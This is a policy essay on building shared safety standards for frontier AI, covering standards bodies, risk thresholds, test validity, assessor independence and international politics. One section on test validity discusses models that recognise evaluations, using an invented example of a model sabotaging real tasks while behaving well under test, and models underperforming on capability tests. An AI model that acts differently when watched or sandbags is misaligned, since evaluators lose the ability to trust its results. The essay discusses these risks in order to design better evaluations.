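ISO usually takes about three years to get from a proposal to a published standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) notes that ISO then reviews the standard every five years. This is slow for frontier AI. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in the 32-step simulated cyberattack. At ISO's usual pace, a committee that started writing a cyber threshold that month would publish it in about August 2027, about 16 months after Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in April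 2026.

In the United States, organisations rather than countries vote on standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits committees that follow its rules. Anyone a standard would directly affect can take part, and the committee must respond in writing to objections. Members see any unresolved objections before they settle their votes, and objectors can appeal. A typical committee approves a standard if two-thirds of those voting are in favour.

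ANSI also expects balance between interest groups. Its usual test limits any one group to a third of a committee's members for safety standards, and to less than a majority for other standards. On a 30-member committee, 10 developers who all vote no can't block a standard that the other 20 members support, but 14 developers can block one that the other 16 support. Whether a committee treats its frontier AI project as a safety standard can therefore affect whether developers are able to block it. Even on a balanced committee, members may not have equal influence, because a large company can pay several people to attend meetings for three years and a small charity can't.

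### Projects under way

The ANSI-accredited InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs the American project most directly about frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, universities and civil society to join the project on 16 June. The standard, INCITS 594, will cover the whole process of managing risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber and biological threats.

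The announcement does not name the project's proposer, mention thresholds or give a completion date. The Frontier Model Forum publicly supports the project, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, was due to lead a session on it at ANSI's July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum had already suggested that the industry agree on what "significant" help with an attack means. INCITS 594 would be a suitable place to do that, and people from outside the industry could object there to a weak definition.

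ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that SC 42's April meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China. Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It is meant to make results from different testers comparable, which a common threshold would require.

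A second SC 42 project, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, covers the sources of risk, the people who face it, and ways to analyse and treat it. Its stated scope does not include how much risk is acceptable. The ballot on whether to start the project opened in October 2024, and a catalogue of standards still listed it at that stage about a year later. It would be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

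The EU's AI Act allows for official European standards on general-purpose models, and developers can rely on the code of practice until such standards exist. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and there appears to be no official standard for general-purpose models yet. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want rapidly evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to fill the gap. This would be faster than ISO's process, but nobody would have to balance competing interests or answer objections.

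*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which Britain's AI Security Institute released on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to develop best practice with AI companies. That best practice could later inform formal standards, but the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It thinks capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. A standard that applied only at release would miss those risks.

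The institute's influence depends on companies' willingness to work with it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make them share their models. Voluntary cooperation has still allowed it to find dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but a company can stop cooperating when a proposed practice becomes expensive.

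The British institute also belongs to a network of similar bodies in nine other places, including the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first agreed guidance on testing in July. The guidance (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) leaves out attempts to break safeguards and tests that need specialist experts, and refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing AI agents. Starting with simpler tests is reasonable, but most thresholds for frontier AI depend on at least one of these harder kinds of testing.

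### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for US-led international standards for frontier models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), the work would go through CAISI (the US testing body) and national industry bodies. It would build on institutes in ten countries, including Britain, India and Japan but not China.

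OpenAI proposes standards in three areas:

- Developers would measure their progress towards AI that builds its own successors, and how much research their systems already do on their own.
- The standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review.
- Companies would classify and report incidents using common severity levels.

The trigger for human review would be a mild threshold, since someone would have to look at the process but not necessarily stop it. OpenAI ruled out using the standards as "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. The company compares this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

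Aviation is a better precedent for a stricter system than for OpenAI's September proposal. Countries agree on technical standards for aircraft, but airlines also can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. The proposal would provide shared standards and leave certification to governments, which may never introduce it. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI supports international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The September proposal could provide the measurements for such an agreement, but it would not oblige developers to slow or stop.

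A standard also needs people who can check whether a company follows it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found to turn international standards into criteria that independent assessors can apply. If a standard only requires a company to set suitable thresholds, however, assessors can check that the thresholds exist but have little basis for calling them too lax.

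### What companies and standards bodies could borrow from each other

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards on risk and safety. They found that the frameworks give more specific instructions for frontier AI, while the standards require better reasons for each decision. The table summarises what each would gain from the other.

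| Part of the process | What standards could take from company frameworks | What company frameworks could take from standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A starting list of severe risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks | A systematic search for other risks, and an account of what the company doesn't know |
| Setting limits | Capability thresholds linked to safeguards | Reasons for each threshold, and the likelihood and severity of harm it represents |
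| Testing | Quick tests that trigger deeper ones, and realistic tools for the model | A method for turning test results into an estimate of risk |
| Reducing risk | Safeguards designed for AI, such as filters and staged release | Evidence that the safeguards work, and a decision about the residual risk |
| Oversight | Outside testing and incident reporting | Enough resources, and a clear split between managing risk and overseeing it |

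Setting limits would require the most work from companies. OpenAI, for example, uses the label "High" for both biological and cyber capabilities, but outsiders can't tell whether it means the same amount of risk in both. If "High" means ten expected deaths a year in one case and a thousand in the other, the company may be spending its effort on the wrong danger. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend tying every threshold to likelihood and severity, and making levels consistent across risks.

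Frontier AI standards would also benefit from a rule in ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. A manufacturer can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect the dangers. Frontier developers often argue that a model is safe because it resembles an older one. Under this rule, if the new model could work alone for longer, for example, the company would have to explain why that does not create a new way to cause harm.

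Combining the two approaches would be harder than it looks from the table. Traditional standards start from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. A single company can also revise its own framework quickly, as Anthropic did when it reworded its weapons threshold within weeks. A committee would be slower, but it could keep some of that speed by putting stable matters, such as definitions and the method for deriving a threshold, in the standard itself and letting a testing institute update the list of tests.

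### Which problems need more research

Only some of the obstacles to a common standard require new science to overcome. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues sort unresolved questions into three types: those where researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where frontier AI conflicts with established ways of managing risk, and those where organisations fail to apply what people already agree on.

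The paper identifies ten problems in planning, the stage that includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, and classifies none of them as a lack of scientific consensus. The classifications are quite different for risk analysis, which includes testing.

| Stage | Lack of scientific consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Failure to apply what is agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
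| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |

These counts reflect the judgement of Ziosi and colleagues, who warn that a short list of problems may only mean that people have explored an area less. Still, the counts weaken one common reason for delay, which is that a committee must wait for better science before choosing an acceptable level of risk. Science probably won't settle that choice. A committee has a much better reason to delay if it can't yet write a reliable test.

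The classification is less helpful for disagreements over interests and values. For instance, Ziosi and colleagues describe the lack of independent assessors as a failure of implementation. That is true, but companies also benefit from choosing their own assessors, and better guidance alone won't change that.

The order in which people solve the problems also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's blueprint for US rules for presenting its requirements as a list when they are a sequence. The blueprint's severe-risk tests, comparable reports and outside audits all have prerequisites that it doesn't state. A common threshold also has prerequisites, most importantly a unit of risk, a test and a level.

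### A shared unit of risk

The EU code permits developers to report risk estimates in different formats, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Three developers could report the same cyber risk to the AI Office as "moderate", as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of €100 million to €1 billion in damage, and as a probability distribution. Nobody could add the three estimates together or tell which developer had accepted the most risk.

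Some harms can't be measured in a common unit. Researchers struggle to express discrimination as a probability and a severity, and they have no historical data from which to estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system. A single score for all harms would hide these differences and look more precise than it is.

A standard can use several measures of one risk instead of a single score. Established guidance on risk assessment allows this, provided that the scales are suitable and people can compare them. A frontier AI standard could ask each developer to estimate the yearly chance that its model contributes to an event that kills at least 100 people, with separate estimates for at least 10,000 and at least a million. Developers could answer in probability bands. Other laws could deal with discrimination. The committee would not have to agree beforehand on how large a chance is acceptable.

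A consensus standard would have to choose one baseline for measuring added risk, since developers currently use several. Ziosi and colleagues treat the resulting confusion as a failure to apply what people already know, which seems right. A committee could resolve much of the confusion by choosing a date for the baseline.

### A valid test

A test in a standard has to measure the same thing for every developer, and current tests often don't. Small changes in the wording of a task can greatly change a model's score. Evaluators also tend to give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have. Most tests involve a single model, although companies increasingly deploy several together.

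Better reporting would help with some of this. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose the exact system they tested, the tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. A standard could require these disclosures now. Readers could then see whether, for example, one company had allowed ten attempts and another a hundred, even before anyone agreed on the right number.

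Disclosure does not help if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. In Kaplan's comparison of four recent Claude models, the one that behaved best was also the most likely to show signs of recognising a test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sabotages 10 per cent of the tasks it thinks are real and none of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of evaluation tasks, evaluators will see sabotage in only 1 per cent of them, a tenth of the real rate. A model may also suspect a test and behave as usual, so suspicion does not prove that it is hiding anything. But good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspected a test.

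A model's ability to recognise tests is a less serious problem when the tests measure dangerous capabilities, because a model can underperform but can't demonstrate a skill it lacks. Developers can make underperforming harder by training a copy of the model on the task, which often brings out abilities it did not show at first. For tests of behaviour, a standard could require evaluators to report how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and require a larger safety margin when the rate is high. It could also require evidence from real use, where there are fewer signs of an evaluation for a model to detect.

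Evidence from real use is currently patchy. Companies mostly choose for themselves how much to disclose about where people use their models, what people use them for and what harm results. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on voluntary reports and probably over-represent events that attract publicity. Aviation has had much better incident reporting for decades, so a standards committee could copy much of its design.

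### An agreed level

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Experts who agree on a unit of measurement and a test can still disagree about these definitions, because they depend partly on values. A standards committee also has a weaker claim than a legislature to decide how much danger the public should accept.

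Some established methods for setting an acceptable level of risk suit companies better than the public. Risk bearing capacity, for example, starts from how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A company with enough money and good lawyers might survive an accident that killed thousands of people. Cost-benefit analysis does account for harm to the public, but it works poorly when probabilities are very uncertain and many harms have no obvious price.

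Another method, robust decision making, comes from climate and disaster planning. People test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. Suppose half of a committee thinks a model would lead to 50 serious cyberattacks a year and the other half thinks it would lead to five. They may find that vetting customers keeps the harm tolerable in both cases, while a public release is tolerable only in the second. They can then agree to vet customers without agreeing on the forecast. Nobody has tested the method much on frontier AI, but it is promising for committees whose members are unlikely to agree on the numbers.

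A standard can also define a set of levels and let others choose which level applies. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. At the strictest, a system in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The required level depends on the danger in each application. A frontier AI standard could similarly define several risk levels, and legislatures could decide which level a model must meet before release. Europe and America could then choose different levels but use the same tests.

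ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal rules, proposes minimum standards that could be raised but never lowered. This makes it safer to start with a modest limit, since lobbying can't weaken it later, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a regulator set a pass mark on a test that turned out to have little to do with real attacks, companies might have to keep meeting it for years. The rule should therefore protect the level of safety, not the score on a particular test. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would provide a chance to start again.

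### Costs that rivals may avoid

Suppose strict safeguards would cost each of five developers $50 million a year, and any developer that adopted them alone would lose another $500 million in business to the others. Each might pay $50 million to reduce the chance of a disaster that would be blamed on the whole industry, but none would want to lose $550 million. A common standard could solve the problem if all five adopted it together.

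Google DeepMind and Anthropic similarly argue that industry practices could prevent a "race to the bottom". OpenAI has promised to build a voluntary effort with other laboratories, with or without government support. These offers are worth taking seriously, because a company willing to accept a burden if its rivals did too would benefit from a standard. A standard could be designed to take effect only once a certain number of developers had adopted it, as many treaties are.

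Voluntary adoption is weak when a developer stays out, because that developer may attract the users whom the others turn away. The others would then have a reason to relax their own safeguards, as OpenAI's framework permits under some conditions. Voluntary adoption can therefore spare companies most of the commercial cost while leaving the public exposed to most of the harm.

Adopting a common text doesn't guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, although xAI and Mistral had both signed the safety chapter of the EU code. The grades reflect an advocacy group's criteria.

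Governments can press developers to adopt a common standard even without a law that applies to all of them. RAND describes several ways to enforce security standards for AI. Governments could impose them on high-risk developers or buy only from developers they have authorised, and an industry consortium could certify companies that comply. Governments have more influence as buyers now that AI companies are seeking military work. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. A defence ministry could require its suppliers to meet the common threshold for all their models, including those sold to the public, but it may be reluctant to exclude the supplier with the most capable model.

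### Evidence that companies can share

A committee that sets a threshold needs to know why a model becomes dangerous at that point. For biological weapons, an attacker could learn from a full explanation which steps are hardest and how to get past them. The explanation might also reveal a company's methods to its competitors, whose staff may sit on the same committee. Consensus standards get their legitimacy from an open process, but that openness makes some thresholds difficult to discuss.

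Checking compliance raises the same difficulty. Assessors who see only a model's answers are likely to miss some risks. They may need access to its inner workings or training data, which a company has good reason to protect from theft. Assessors also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass. Ziosi and colleagues call this the problem of "mutual privacy" and say researchers have barely explored it.

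Secure facilities could partly solve this problem. An assessor would test a model with secret questions inside a protected computer system, and only the result would leave the system. A public standard could specify the kind of test, the pass mark and the institution that holds the questions, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper secret. The public would have to trust the institution instead of each developer.

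That trust requires assessors who are independent of the companies they assess. In many early AI audits, the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes prevent publication of the results. Financial auditing has long had similar conflicts, so the remedies are familiar and need no scientific breakthrough. A regulator could keep a list of approved assessors and rotate them between companies, a shared fund could pay them, and the law could protect their right to publish critical findings.

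Companies also need to give assessors access. The British parliamentary committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers over access and the lack of independent verification. A standard can describe the access an assessor should have, but someone still needs the power to require it. Otherwise, a company can withhold the most revealing evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

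### Governments with different aims

Governments disagree about what standards are for. In the EU, a standard can become the normal way to comply with a binding law. The British institute wants best practice without new requirements, although a parliamentary committee has pointed out that there is no power to stop dangerous work. The White House relies mainly on voluntary commitments. The same sentence in an international standard could therefore have serious legal consequences in the EU and almost none in the United States, and companies will lobby national delegations accordingly.

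Many governments also want their own companies to lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they see as vital to their security. A government that thinks this way will be suspicious of a limit that its rivals helped to write, especially one that would take effect just as its own companies were catching up.

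Governments can agree on how to measure capabilities without agreeing on limits. If American and Chinese laboratories measured cyber capabilities in the same way, each government could see roughly how close the other's companies were to a dangerous level, and either could propose a joint limit later. SC 42 is better placed for this than the group of institutes in OpenAI's proposal, because China already takes part in it. But SC 42 is also slower, and its members' votes could depend on wider disputes between their governments.

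Governments' interests are closest on biological weapons, because no government wants a terrorist group to be able to start a pandemic that could kill its own citizens wherever it began. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder, since several governments carry them out and may want models that are good at them. However, developers have a usable shared test for cyber capabilities but none for biology, so even governments willing to agree on a biological limit would have no shared way to measure it.
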